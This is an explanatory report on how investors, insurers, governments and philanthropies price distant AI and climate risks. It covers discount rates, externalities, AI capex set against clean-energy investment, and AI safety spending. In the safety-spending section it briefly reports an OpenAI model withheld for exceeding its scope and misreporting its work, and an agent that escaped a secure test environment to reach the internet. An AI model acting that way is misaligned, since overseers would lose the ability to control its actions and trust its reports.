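# How Investors and Funders Price Long-Horizon Risks from AI and Climate Change

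## What does it mean for a market to price a distant risk?

A market prices a risk when the chance of a bad outcome changes what buyers will pay today for a financial asset. A financial asset is a claim on future money. A share is a claim on a company's profits, a bond on interest and repayment, and an insurance policy on a payout if something goes wrong. A risk is distant if its worst outcome may be decades away, as with severe climate change or a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Investors take a position on these risks, intentionally or not, when they buy shares in AI companies, lend money for data centres or insure coastal houses. Governments and charities also take a position when they decide how much to spend on prevention, though what they buy usually has no market price.

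### What discounting does to a distant loss

Lenders charge interest, so money that arrives later is worth less than money in hand. At 3%, to take the example in *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), £103 due in a year has a present value of £100. The 3% is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future gain or loss is marked down to its value today. At a discount rate of r, a loss of L that lies t years away has a present value of L / (1 + r)^t. The markdown repeats every year, so over a century small differences in the rate lead to large differences in present value. The table gives the present value of a $1 trillion loss at different discount rates, adjusted for inflation.

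| Years until the loss | at 1.4% | at 2% | at 5.5% | at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $659 billion | $552 billion | $201 billion | $131 billion |
| 100 | $249 billion | $138 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.2 billion |

At a 7% discount rate, then, it makes sense to spend at most about $1.2 billion now to be certain of preventing a $1 trillion loss a century away. At 2%, the limit for preventing the same loss is more than a hundred times as high.

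### One formula for a price

The table treats the loss as certain. Investors face many possible futures, and they do not value a dollar equally in all of them: an extra dollar matters more to someone who has just lost a job or a house. Economists put both facts into one equation:

P = E[M × X]

P is today's price and X is the payoff, which varies across possible futures. M is the stochastic discount factor, the weight investors put today on one unit of consumption in a given future. E is the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. The price is the expected payoff after adjusting each possible payoff up or down for how much investors will need the money when it comes.

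The same equation splits into parts:

P = E[M] × E[X] + cov(M, X)

A danger can affect a price through any of the three terms on the right. It can lower E[X], the expected payoff. It can change E[M], the price of a dollar that arrives in every future, and so change the discount rate. Or it can act through the covariance, which is negative when the asset pays least in the futures where investors need money most. Buyers then pay less for the asset and earn more on average, and that extra expected return is the risk premium. Cochrane (2017) explains the high average return on shares by their tendency to fall at particularly inconvenient times.

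An invented example shows how these parts can be hard to tell apart in a price. Suppose a share will pay $100 next year if all goes well and $50 if a disaster strikes, and the chance of disaster is 2%. Investors put a weight of 0.96 on a dollar in the good state and 1.96 on a dollar in the disaster, which is roughly right for a slightly impatient person whose spending grows by 2% in a normal year and halves in a disaster. The share then costs $96.04. A safe bond that pays $100 in either state costs $98, so the safe interest rate is about 2%. Half of the $1.96 gap comes from the share's lower expected payoff ($99 instead of $100), and the other half is the risk premium.

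The day before, when the same investors thought disaster impossible, the share and the bond both cost $96, and the safe rate was about 4.2%. News of a possible disaster raised the share price by four cents. Investors who fear a bad year want to carry more money into it, which lowers the discount rate and raises the price of every claim on the future. For this share, that increase almost exactly offsets the reduction for disaster risk. The offset is this close only because of the numbers in the example; a share that paid nothing in the disaster would fall to $94.08. An observer who watched only the share price would conclude that investors had ignored the danger, but the gap between the share and bond prices shows that they had priced it in full.

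Actual share prices raise the same difficulty. Cochrane (2011), in *Discount Rates*, studied American shares from 1947 to 2009 and found that high prices relative to dividends were followed by low returns, about one for one, and by almost no extra growth in dividends. He concluded that swings in the ratio of prices to dividends came entirely from discount rates, by which he means the whole expected return, including the risk premium. "Entirely" is probably too strong, because he gives no standard errors for his long-run estimates and six decades in one country include only a few long swings. Still, the finding is a reason not to read a rise in AI shares as a forecast of AI profits, or a fall as a forecast of trouble. Either may only mean that investors have become more or less willing to carry risk.

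### What an efficient market does and does not promise

The economist Eugene Fama defined an efficient market in 1970 as one in which prices fully reflect available information. Competition among traders brings this about. If a signal suggests that an asset will be worth more later, traders buy it until its price rises to match, and the signal is then useless to the next trader. It follows, Cochrane (2013) writes in *Eugene Fama*, that nobody should earn steady profits without taking risk. The evidence supports this claim fairly well. Mechanical trading rules forecast share prices no better than luck, and professional fund managers as a group do no better than chance.

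Efficiency in Fama's sense is a modest claim. An efficient market can still crash, so long as nobody could have predicted the crash, and it can contain badly regulated banks. Efficiency does not mean that prices lead to good decisions for society, or that investors have information nobody has produced yet. When there is little evidence about a danger, an efficient price reflects a poorly informed guess.

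Efficiency is also hard to test. When the interviewer Walker, in *Eugene Fama*, suggested that efficient prices should roughly follow a random walk, Fama answered "False". Nobody can say whether a price reflects all information without first saying what the price ought to be, which takes a model of risk and of the reward for bearing it. Every test of efficiency therefore tests both the market and the model, which Fama calls the joint hypothesis problem. In December 2008, for example, share prices had collapsed and expected returns had risen, yet many university endowments sold. They may have judged, reasonably, that they could not take risks while the economy was falling apart. They may have panicked, or indebted funds may have had to sell and found few buyers. Cochrane grants that all of these explanations fit the facts known so far. Someone who claims that markets ignore the danger from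 AI likewise needs a model of what prices would look like if they did not.

### Why a danger everyone knows about can be missing

Even a perfectly efficient market prices only the costs and benefits that reach the owner of the asset. An externality, such as pollution, is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who died on 30 October 2026, built his career on the point that the world burns too much fossil fuel unless polluters pay for the damage. Prices can also leave out benefits. Business Standard's *William Nordhaus, Nobel laureate who put a price on carbon, dies* cites his estimate that American producers kept only about 2.2% of the returns from technological advances between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers.

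A company's share price can reflect only a small part of the expected damage from a catastrophe it might cause, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the risk can lower the company's value by at most $10 billion, leaving aside discounting and the risk premium. Even well-informed investors would leave out the other $90 billion, because other people bear it.

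Extinction also removes the payoff, but by leaving no one to collect it. An investor who expected humanity to die out could correctly bet against every share on the market and never get to spend the winnings. Insurance would be equally useless, since no one would be left to pay or receive a claim. The danger can still affect prices through the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. With a hazard rate of 1% a year, there is only a 74% chance that anyone will be alive to receive a payment due in 30 years, which reduces its value about as much as adding one percentage point to the discount rate. A known extinction risk would therefore reduce the value of all long-dated claims more or less alike, and would show up, if anywhere, in interest rates. A disaster that people expect to survive pushes interest rates the other way, as in the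 case of the share and the bond. Any effect of extinction risk on prices would reflect only lost income. The lives lost, and those of everyone who would have come after, are an externality too.

### Which rate should apply to the far future?

When a market price leaves out a cost, a government that wants to add it back must choose its own discount rate. The US government's estimate of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide was $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes much of the difference to discount rates.

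Most of the argument starts from a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928: r = δ + η × g. Here r is the discount rate, and δ is pure impatience, the discount people apply to the future merely because it is the future. The term g is growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. The formula is a special case of the stochastic discount factor that assumes one future with steady growth instead of many possible futures.

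Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. He argued on ethical grounds that people should not count for less because they are born later. He accepted only one reason for discounting future welfare, that there might be no future people, so his 0.1% is an annual risk of extinction. Over a century, that compounds to a chance of almost 10%.

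Nordhaus objected that "the Review's radical revision arises because of an extreme assumption about discounting". His own model at the time used 1.5% for impatience and 2 for η, which with growth of about 2% gives roughly 5.5%. He wanted the rate to match the returns people can earn, because if ordinary investment pays 5.5%, a project that pays 1.4% leaves our descendants poorer than ordinary investment would. In the table, the same loss a century away weighs about fifty times more at Stern's rate than at Nordhaus's. The weak point in Nordhaus's case is that nobody keeps a fund invested for a hundred years on behalf of the people whom climate change will harm, and that market returns come from the choices of people alive now. Stern's weak point is that people plainly do not behave as his rate implies.

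Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, offered a way around part of this disagreement. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 2% or 7%. An investor should average the present values of the $1 trillion loss at the two rates, $138 billion and $1.2 billion, which gives about $70 billion. That corresponds to a single rate of 2.7%. Averaging the rates instead gives 4.5%, which puts the loss at only about $12 billion. For a loss 30 years away, averaging present values gives a rate of 3.6%. The rate declines with distance because compounding shrinks the present value faster at the high rate, so the average depends more and more on the low one. In the limit, only the lowest possible rate counts. Britain and France now use declining rates for public projects.

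The result holds only if uncertainty about rates persists, because the effect fades if rates reliably drift back to a known average. The project must also be small relative to the world economy, and its returns must not depend on how the world turns out. Protection against catastrophe falls far short of this last condition, since it pays off when the world has turned out badly. Stern and Nordhaus both assumed that future people will be richer than we are. If they are poorer instead, g is negative, an extra dollar is worth more to them than to us, and the right discount rate for money that reaches them may be below zero.

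### The tragedy of the horizon, and what AI lacks

The best-known account of why institutions neglect distant risks is Mark Carney's speech to London's insurers, *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* (2015). Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, argued that the catastrophic effects of climate change lie beyond the business cycle, the political cycle and the horizon of central banks, which is about two years for monetary policy and about a decade for financial stability. He warned that by the time climate change becomes a defining issue for financial stability, it may already be too late.

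A distant risk can affect prices today even when investors have short horizons. A fund that plans to sell a seaside hotel in five years still cares about flooding in 2060 if the next buyer, or a later one, will care. Resale gives investors no such reason to care when the cost won't fall on anything that someone owns today. In this sense, Carney's tragedy of the horizon is an externality spread over time. He describes the present generation as imposing a cost on later ones that it has no direct incentive to fix.

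Much climate damage falls on property people own, and insurers can measure it. Carney reported that insured losses from weather had risen, after inflation, from about $10 billion a year in the 1980s to about $50 billion a year in the decade before he spoke. Lloyd's of London estimated that 20 centimetres of sea-level rise at the tip of Manhattan had added 30% to insured losses in New York from Superstorm Sandy in 2012. General insurers sell short policies and can change the premium at each renewal, so they don't have to price the risks of 2060 today. The losers from climate policy are fairly easy to identify too. Carney cited an estimate that the world could burn only a fifth to a third of its proven fossil fuel reserves and stay within two degrees of warming. Governments and state-owned companies hold most of those reserves, but private investors are also exposed. By Carney's count, 19%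 of the companies in London's FTSE 100 share index were in natural resources and extraction. How well property and carbon prices reflect these risks is an empirical question. By some estimates Carney quoted, even insurers' models may have understated losses by as much as half. Some householders in the Caribbean could no longer buy private cover.

Insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a yearly frequency, and no equivalent of a flood map to show which property is exposed. They have to base any hazard rate on argument and expert judgement, and a severe enough event could ruin them along with their customers. Economists call markets incomplete when some risks cannot be traded or insured at any price. The worst AI risks are in that condition from the start, whereas climate change made some houses uninsurable after insurers had decades of data.

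The institutions that allocate money differ widely in their exposure to such losses. Venture funds buy stakes in young companies and hope that a few great successes will pay for many failures, usually within about ten years. Hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, build most AI data centres. Lenders, including banks, bond buyers and private credit funds, earn a fixed return at best, so they care mainly about whether the borrower survives until the loan is due. Pension funds owe money to people who will retire decades from now. Index funds own a slice of nearly every large listed company, so they lose when one company harms the others. Insurers take on other people's risks for a premium and are also large investors. Philanthropies need no financial return and can fund prevention that nobody could sell. Governments can tax a harm, ban it or pay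 to prevent it. Only they can force an externality into a price, but politicians would have to do so within the political cycle that Carney described.

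## How much money goes to AI, to climate mitigation and to making AI safe?

No single set of accounts covers these kinds of spending, so a comparison has to combine counts that different people made for different purposes. For AI, the best guide is capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power plants. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the quarterly capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, gives a 2025 figure for five technology companies. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) covers spending on every form of energy, and the research company BloombergNEF (2026) publishes a rival total for the shift away from fossil fuels. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes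 and colleagues, 2026), from the Climate Policy Initiative, a research and advisory group, tracks money for climate action.

There is no agreed total for funding of AI safety, meaning work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The AI developer Anthropic has given a partial figure, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

| Spending | Period | Amount | Who pays | What it covers | Source |
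|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of five technology companies | 2025 | Over $400 billion | Private | All long-lived assets, AI or not | IEA |
| Capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2026, forecasts as of October | $720–740 billion | Private | All long-lived assets, AI or not | Fitzgerald |
| Data centres worldwide | 2025 | $565 billion | Mostly private | Equipment and energy supply for all data centres | IEA |
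| Venture funding of AI start-ups | 2025 | About a third of all venture deal value | Mostly private | Stakes in young companies | IEA |
| Clean energy investment | 2026, estimate | $2.2 trillion | Mixed | Renewables, nuclear, grids, storage, efficiency, electrification | IEA |
| Energy transition investment | 2025 | $2.3 trillion | Mixed | Similar, with much more for electric vehicles | BloombergNEF |
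| Climate finance | 2024 | $2.0 trillion | Mixed, about 61% private | Cutting emissions and adapting to warming | Abraham and colleagues |
| Venture funding of energy start-ups | 2025 | $28.5 billion | Mostly private | Stakes in young companies | IEA |
| Climate philanthropy | 2024 | An unknown part of a $24 billion "other" category | Private | Gifts, together with money from investment funds and others | Abraham and colleagues |
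| Anthropic's safety work | One week in July 2026 | About 6% of AI research computing | Private | Computing power only | Hindustan Times |
| Philanthropic and government spending on AI safety | – | No agreed total | Mixed | No agreed definition | – |

The rows overlap, so they cannot be added together. One new solar farm can appear in the clean energy, energy transition and climate finance totals. When an AI start-up spends its venture funding on rented computers, it helps pay for data centres already counted in another company's capital expenditure.

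### How much of the capex is for AI?

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months. According to Fitzgerald, their forecasts for the year rose from more than $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October. The latest forecasts predate the fall in AI shares in November, but the companies had already spent about 70% of that amount by the end of September, so the total for 2026 is unlikely to be far from that range.

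None of these forecasts separates AI spending from the companies' other spending. The same data centre can run a chatbot and a company's payroll, and Amazon also builds warehouses. A rough way to estimate the AI share is to subtract what the companies spent in 2024, which Fitzgerald's figures imply was about $250 billion. If ordinary cloud computing, warehouses and offices cost that much in 2026, AI accounts for the other $480 billion. This probably understates AI spending, since a good deal of the 2024 total was already for AI, although growth in the ordinary cloud business would have the opposite effect.

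The four companies are also only part of the industry. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, says SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, though some of this money presumably goes to rockets and satellites. Chinese cloud companies and smaller data centre operators are missing as well. The IEA's $565 billion for 2025 includes them, but it also includes data centres unrelated to AI, and about $105 billion of it is for energy.

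### What counts as climate money?

Wind and solar make up less than a third of the $2.2 trillion that the IEA counts as clean energy spending. The IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026) lists about $665 billion for renewable power, including hydropower, and about $550 billion for electricity grids. Another $350 billion or so goes to efficiency, over $100 billion to battery storage and over $80 billion to nuclear power. Most of the remaining $400 billion or so pays for switching cars, heating and industry to electricity. Grids carry power from coal plants as well as wind farms. Some of the new lines serve data centres, so part of this "clean" total is spending on AI.

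BloombergNEF's total of $2.3 trillion is close to the IEA's partly by coincidence. BloombergNEF includes $893 billion for electric vehicles and their chargers, and without electric transport its total falls to about $1.4 trillion. The IEA counts only about $400 billion for electrification of every kind, including vehicles, so it must count much less of the price of each car. Depending on the method, buying an electric car instead of a petrol one adds either the car's full price, perhaps $40,000, or only the difference in price between the two.

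Dollars are also a poor measure of how much clean energy gets built. A gigawatt of solar capacity cost about $3 billion in 2015 and about $0.7 billion in 2025. Yearly solar investment rose from $170 billion to $400 billion over that decade, but the capacity added each year rose almost tenfold. By contrast, the IEA expects spending on grids to rise by nearly 20% in 2026, partly because transformers and cables have become more expensive.

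Climate finance is a wider category than clean energy because it covers both mitigation, which means cutting or removing greenhouse gas emissions, and adaptation, such as flood defences. Mitigation receives nearly all of the money. Abraham and colleagues count $1.9 trillion for mitigation in 2024, $64 billion for adaptation and another $36 billion for projects that serve both. They leave out trading in existing assets, because it builds nothing new, and insurance and guarantees, which may never pay out. Their early estimate for 2025 is about $2.06 trillion, an increase of around 2.5%. They estimate that the world needs at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, about three times the present total.

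Most of the $2 trillion in climate finance comes from lenders and owners who expect a return, or from buyers who want the product. Private sources supplied about $1.2 trillion in 2024, including $333 billion from households that bought things like electric cars, heat pumps and rooftop solar panels. Grants and cheap public loans came to $185 billion, or 9% of the total. The IEA found that in 2025, banks that had once joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate group that has since disbanded, increased their financing of renewable projects about as fast as banks that never joined. It concludes that returns and cash flows drive this lending, with help from government policy. The $2 trillion therefore doesn't measure what people would pay to avoid a hotter planet. Much of it would be spent even by people who never thought about the climate, partly because earlier subsidies made the technology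 cheap.

Philanthropy, which needs no financial return, is hard to separate out in these totals because Abraham and colleagues group it with institutional investors, funds and unidentified sources. The whole group provided $24 billion. Even if all of that were philanthropy, it would be 1.2% of climate finance. The figure may miss some gifts for research or campaigning, which are harder to track than a loan for a wind farm. Philanthropy could still matter a lot despite its small share, since a grant that helps to change a law can move far more money than the grant itself.

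### AI capex is about a third of clean energy investment

AI capex and clean energy investment are the closest to like for like of the measures in the table, because both count the building of physical things and leave out most running costs. The midpoint of the four companies' capex forecasts for 2026 is $730 billion, or 33% of the IEA's $2.2 trillion for clean energy.

The ratio depends heavily on the definitions. Counting only the $480 billion of capex above the 2024 level lowers it to 22%. Adding SpaceX to the four companies, and counting only clean power, grids, storage and low-emissions fuels on the climate side, raises it to 57%. A fair range is from about a fifth to somewhat over a half, with a third as a reasonable middle. Under any of these definitions, AI is one of the largest investment programmes in the world. The four companies alone plan to spend more in 2026 than the whole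 world will spend on renewable power projects.

The ratio has roughly doubled in a year. In 2025, capex of a little over $400 billion was about 17% of BloombergNEF's total. Nearly all of the change comes from AI, because clean energy investment is growing by single-digit percentages.

Forecasts suggest that the ratio may now level off. Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that the European Central Bank's November review cites forecasts of about $5.5 trillion in total capex by America's biggest technology companies by 2030. BloombergNEF's base case has energy transition investment averaging $2.9 trillion a year over the next five years, or $14.5 trillion altogether. If the two forecasts cover roughly the same years, the technology companies' capex would equal 38% of energy transition investment. The AI forecast is much less certain, since companies can cut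 chip orders faster than governments and utilities can abandon half-built grids. AI spending also needs renewing sooner, as chips may be out of date within a few years, while a transmission line can last for decades.

These ratios cannot show whether AI takes money that would otherwise have gone to clean energy, because a ratio can double when one side grows without affecting the other.

### Venture funding looks quite different

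Venture funding is a better guide than capex to what investors hope for next. The IEA estimates that AI start-ups received about a third of all venture funding in 2025, after the amount they raised more than doubled in a year. Energy start-ups raised $28.5 billion that year, the least since 2020 and the third annual fall in a row. Early figures for 2026 point to about $18 billion.

The IEA gives no dollar total for AI, but if AI start-ups took a third of the world's venture funding, they raised several times as much as energy start-ups. The two would be equal only if all venture funding came to about $86 billion, which is far below any recent year. Energy venture funding equals only a little over 1% of clean energy investment, whereas AI start-ups are among the main developers of their technology and can raise enormous sums. Before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic hoped to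 raise as much as $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times. That would be public rather than venture money, but it is about three and a half times what all the world's energy start-ups raised in 2025.

Part of the fall in energy funding comes from a maturing industry, which makes the fall less alarming. Start-ups in electric vehicles and other transport raised $15 billion in 2021 and $6 billion in 2025, largely because established manufacturers now dominate the market and pay for their own research, leaving less room for new companies. Across energy, funding for early-stage companies has fallen by 15% since 2022, compared with 40% for later-stage companies. Fusion companies raised $2 billion in 2025.

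By contrast, BloombergNEF found that equity finance for climate technology rose in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global clean energy investment hit record US$2.3 trillion in 2025* (2026). Both findings may be right, since equity finance can include share sales by larger companies that venture figures leave out. Some investments could also be counted as either AI or energy. For example, KoBold Metals raised $535 million in 2025 to look for minerals with the help of AI, and the IEA counts it under energy.

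### How much goes to making AI safe?

Anthropic said in September 2026 that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July. Reuters reviewed the company's confidential prospectus the same month and found no figure for safety spending. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that safety work is "resource-intensive", that its returns are unclear, and that it must share limited funds with computing power and expensive staff.

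Turning the 6% into a ratio of safety spending to development spending takes some guesswork. A single week may not be typical, and outsiders cannot check how the company sorted its projects. Computing is also only part of the cost. Safety researchers who study how existing models behave may need fewer chips than those who train new ones, so safety could have a larger share of the payroll. If it had 12% of the payroll, and salaries cost as much as computing, its combined share would be 9%. But the 6% applies only to research. If Anthropic's largest training runs are not counted as research, and use as much computing as research does, safety's share of development computing would be 3%. A plausible range for Anthropic is therefore about 3% to 9%, though both ends rest on illustrative assumptions.

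For the industry as a whole, the ratio could be anywhere from well under 1% to several per cent. Anthropic was founded by people worried about AI risk and talks about it more than most of its rivals, so its share is probably higher than average. If the four big companies spent 6% of their 2026 capex on safety, that would be about $44 billion, more than one and a half times what energy start-ups raised in 2025. Foundations and governments would have to spend a great deal to change these proportions much. If they spent $1 billion a year between them, a figure chosen only for scale, that would equal 0.14% of the four companies' capex.

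Better accounts would help, but deciding what to count as safety spending is harder. In September, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about its work. An AI agent that goes beyond its instructions is dangerous, but it is also a bad product, so OpenAI would want to fix it even if it cared only about sales. Safety budgets look large if they include all such work, but they may be very small if they include only work that a purely commercial company would skip.

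When the IEA measures investment in energy efficiency, it counts only the extra cost of equipment that is more efficient than the local average. The same rule for AI would count only a company's safety spending beyond what its customers would pay for anyway. This is probably the right measure of spending to prevent a catastrophe, but it is also the hardest to observe, because it requires knowing what the company would have done otherwise.

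Some of the largest safety costs would not appear in a budget. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a secure test environment and reached the internet. A pause leaves expensive chips idle and delays sales, but a count of safety spending would not include these losses. Climate finance totals similarly leave out the income that fossil fuel companies give up when they leave oil in the ground.

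Even under generous assumptions, AI safety gets a much smaller share of AI spending than mitigation gets of energy spending. The IEA expects clean energy to receive $2.2 trillion of the $3.4 trillion invested in energy worldwide in 2026, or about 65%. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because a solar farm replaces a coal plant, whereas safety research is done in addition to building an AI model. Solar farms also earn money by selling electricity, but most of the benefit of a lower chance of extinction goes to people who did not fund the research.

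## Does the AI boom draw capital and attention away from climate mitigation?

AI displaces climate mitigation only if some of the money, equipment or attention it receives would otherwise have gone to mitigation. People often say this is happening. *Washington climate tech founders score funding as AI boom drains investor cash* (Stiffler, 2026) describes a philanthropic effort that funded six young companies in Washington state while investors put money into data centres. The six companies may well have struggled to find investors, but that doesn't show that AI was the reason.

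Interest rates and government policy explain most of the fall in venture funding for climate technology. AI borrowing probably makes wind and solar farms more expensive to finance, though the size of the effect is unknown. But technology companies have also become important customers for nuclear and geothermal power.

### Venture funding fell before the AI boom

Climate venture funding began to fall too early for AI to be the main cause. According to Sightline Climate's *H1 2025 climate tech investment* (2025), it dropped by 41% in the first half of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, but the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates from near zero since March 2022. Higher rates hurt start-ups because any profits they make are likely to be many years away. Funding fell another 19% in the first half of 2025. CTVC's *H1 2025 Climate Tech Investment* (2025)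 attributes bankruptcies that year, including that of the battery maker Northvolt, to policy changes and the end of near-zero interest rates.

Climate funding recovered in 2025 and 2026, when AI funding was growing fastest and any drain of money from climate start-ups to AI should have been worst. *Global climate tech investment grows in 2025* (McDonnell, 2026) reports a total of $40.5 billion for 2025, up 8% after two years of decline. CTVC's *H1'26 climate tech funding up 55% to $26bn, thanks to data centers* (2026) reports $26.1 billion in the first half of 2026 alone.

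Funding for everything other than data centres may have barely grown, despite the 55% rise in the total. Data centres that run on low-carbon power received 34% of the money, and two deals, for the developers DayOne and Nscale, made up a quarter of the total. Without data centres, the total is about $17.2 billion, while the 55% rise implies about $16.8 billion for the whole sector a year earlier. (CTVC originally gave $13.2 billion for that earlier period, so it must have revised or widened its count.) A low-carbon data centre emits less than one that runs on gas, but it still adds to electricity demand, so its value as climate mitigation is doubtful.

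Other counts show declines. Latitude Media's *How the 2026 climate tech market is shaping up so far* (2026) cites a total of $41.3 billion for the first half of 2026 from the data company Net Zero Insights, about 5% less than a year earlier. Oliver Wyman's *Nuclear and storage top venture capital energy picks* covers only energy start-ups and finds that their funding fell by 16% in 2025, from $29.1 billion to $24.5 billion, after peaking at $33.4 billion in 2022. Funding outside data centres has therefore probably been flat or falling. That is consistent with some displacement by AI, but other causes could explain it.

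Policy is one of them. In CTVC's figures for the first half of 2026, funding for low-carbon fuels fell by 56% as American subsidies ended and European buyers waited for policy reviews. Funding for carbon removal and similar companies fell by 61%, although some buyers now support these companies with purchase contracts instead of equity. CTVC also cites a study by MIT and Columbia researchers that found about 74% of the clean energy capacity expected under Joe Biden's climate law would survive Donald Trump's rollbacks through 2035. Offshore wind, green hydrogen and some electric vehicle manufacturing account for most of the capacity that would be lost. Policy matters at least as much outside venture funding. Rhodium Group, a research company, finds that worldwide investment in clean power and transport fell in the first half of 2026, mostly because China changed how it pays for renewable power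 and ended a tax break for electric cars.

The case that AI displaces climate investment is strongest for young companies and the funds that specialise in them. *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015* (Rozmaryn, 2026) cites PitchBook data showing that climate-specialist venture funds will probably raise less than $1 billion this year, down from more than $10 billion in 2021. Rozmaryn argues that this matters little because general technology investors now back the same companies. But CTVC's deal count fell by 25% to a five-year low, so the money is reaching fewer companies.

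AI may have contributed to this by making some climate investments more attractive than others. Semafor's *Climate investment shifts toward infrastructure, report finds* (2026) reports that infrastructure funds, which build power plants and grids with mature technology, took 77% of new money raised by climate funds. AI's demand for electricity has made these funds more appealing. Venture funds, meanwhile, are spending their reserves faster than they can replace them, partly because older investments have taken so long to sell. On this evidence, AI moves some climate money from experimental technology to building proven technology, which is good for emissions this decade but possibly bad for them later. To show that AI also takes money out of climate altogether, researchers would need to track individual investors and check whether those who invested most in AI cut their climate investments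 more than others did.

### AI borrowing and the cost of wind and solar

AI could also slow mitigation by raising interest rates for all borrowers, even if no investor abandons it. Technology companies used to fund most of their investment from profits, but the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) finds that AI spending is now so large that they are turning to debt. Global Finance's *AI* (2026) cites a forecast of more than $830 billion for AI infrastructure spending in 2026, about half of what companies with good credit ratings raised in the American bond market last year.

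De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls examined how this borrowing could affect interest rates in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in February 2026. They note that AI companies tend to sell long-term bonds at fixed rates. The price of a long-term bond falls sharply when interest rates rise, so investors want a higher yield before they take on more of that risk. They estimated that AI bonds would add about an eighth as much of this risk to the market in 2026 as the US Treasury's own borrowing. Ramaswamy later put the figure at roughly 15%, according to Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*.

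The pressure can grow even if total borrowing stays the same. Banks also issue many bonds, but they usually take on some of the market's interest-rate risk through swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for floating ones. If AI bonds replace bank bonds, other investors have to carry that risk. De Vere and colleagues found the pattern they expected from such effects in the relationship between Treasury yields and swap rates, but they call this evidence only indicative.

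The market strategist Ed Yardeni, quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026), is more confident. He blames AI for "a classic crowding-out effect, causing Treasury yields to rise". MSCI is more sceptical in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). As AI companies have borrowed more, investors have demanded a larger yield premium, so the companies' bonds are becoming poorer substitutes for Treasuries and more expensive to issue. Banks may also be close to the limit of what they can lend to these companies. Government deficits and inflation push yields up too, and it is hard to separate their effects from AI's.

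If AI does raise yields, wind and solar developers are likely to suffer more than the AI companies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described much AI borrowing as "almost yield-agnostic", according to Fortune (2026), because the companies expect such high returns that they hardly care what interest rate they pay. Interest rates matter more to a solar developer because most of the cost of solar power comes from building the plant.

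The usual measure of that cost is the levelised cost of electricity, the price per megawatt-hour that a plant must earn over its lifetime to cover all its costs, including the return that lenders and owners require. A simple version is:

levelised cost = (K × a) / Q + c, where a = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

K is the cost of building the plant, Q is its yearly output, c is the cost of fuel and upkeep per megawatt-hour, r is the required return and n is the plant's life in years. The factor a turns the building cost into equal yearly payments, like those on a mortgage. Over 30 years, each $1,000 of building cost requires payments of $65 a year at 5% and $89 at 8%. The table applies the formula to two invented plants, each with a capacity of one kilowatt.

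| | Solar farm | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Building cost | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| Yearly output | 2 MWh | 5 MWh |
| Fuel and upkeep per MWh | $5 | $30 |
| Levelised cost at 5% | $44 | $56 |
| Levelised cost at 8% | $58 | $66 |
| Increase | 32% | 17% |

Solar power is cheaper at both rates, but its advantage falls from about $12 to $7 per megawatt-hour. AI borrowing alone is unlikely to raise rates by three percentage points. If it added half a point to the 5% rate, solar power would cost about $2.25 more per megawatt-hour and gas power about $1.50 more. That would stop some marginal projects, but solar would still be cheaper than gas.

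Estimates for actual American plants show the same pattern, and nuclear power is the most sensitive. In Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), raising the required return from 5.4% to 7.7% increases the average cost of solar power from $57 to $69, gas power from $78 to $90, and nuclear power from $153 to $215, a 41% rise for nuclear. The effect may matter most where capital is already scarce. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, finds that more than 90% of new large renewable projects produce power at a lower cost than the cheapest new fossil alternative. The agency's head writes in the foreword that in many markets the cost of capital, no longer technology, holds renewables back.

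### Turbines, grid connections and skilled workers

The best-documented shortage is of gas turbines, and it mostly hurts gas power. The agency estimates that this shortage has roughly doubled the capital cost of a new American combined-cycle gas plant, according to North American Clean Energy's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025*. Solar and wind farms don't need gas turbines. Lazard expects wind, solar and storage to supply most new American capacity in the near term because developers can build them quickly.

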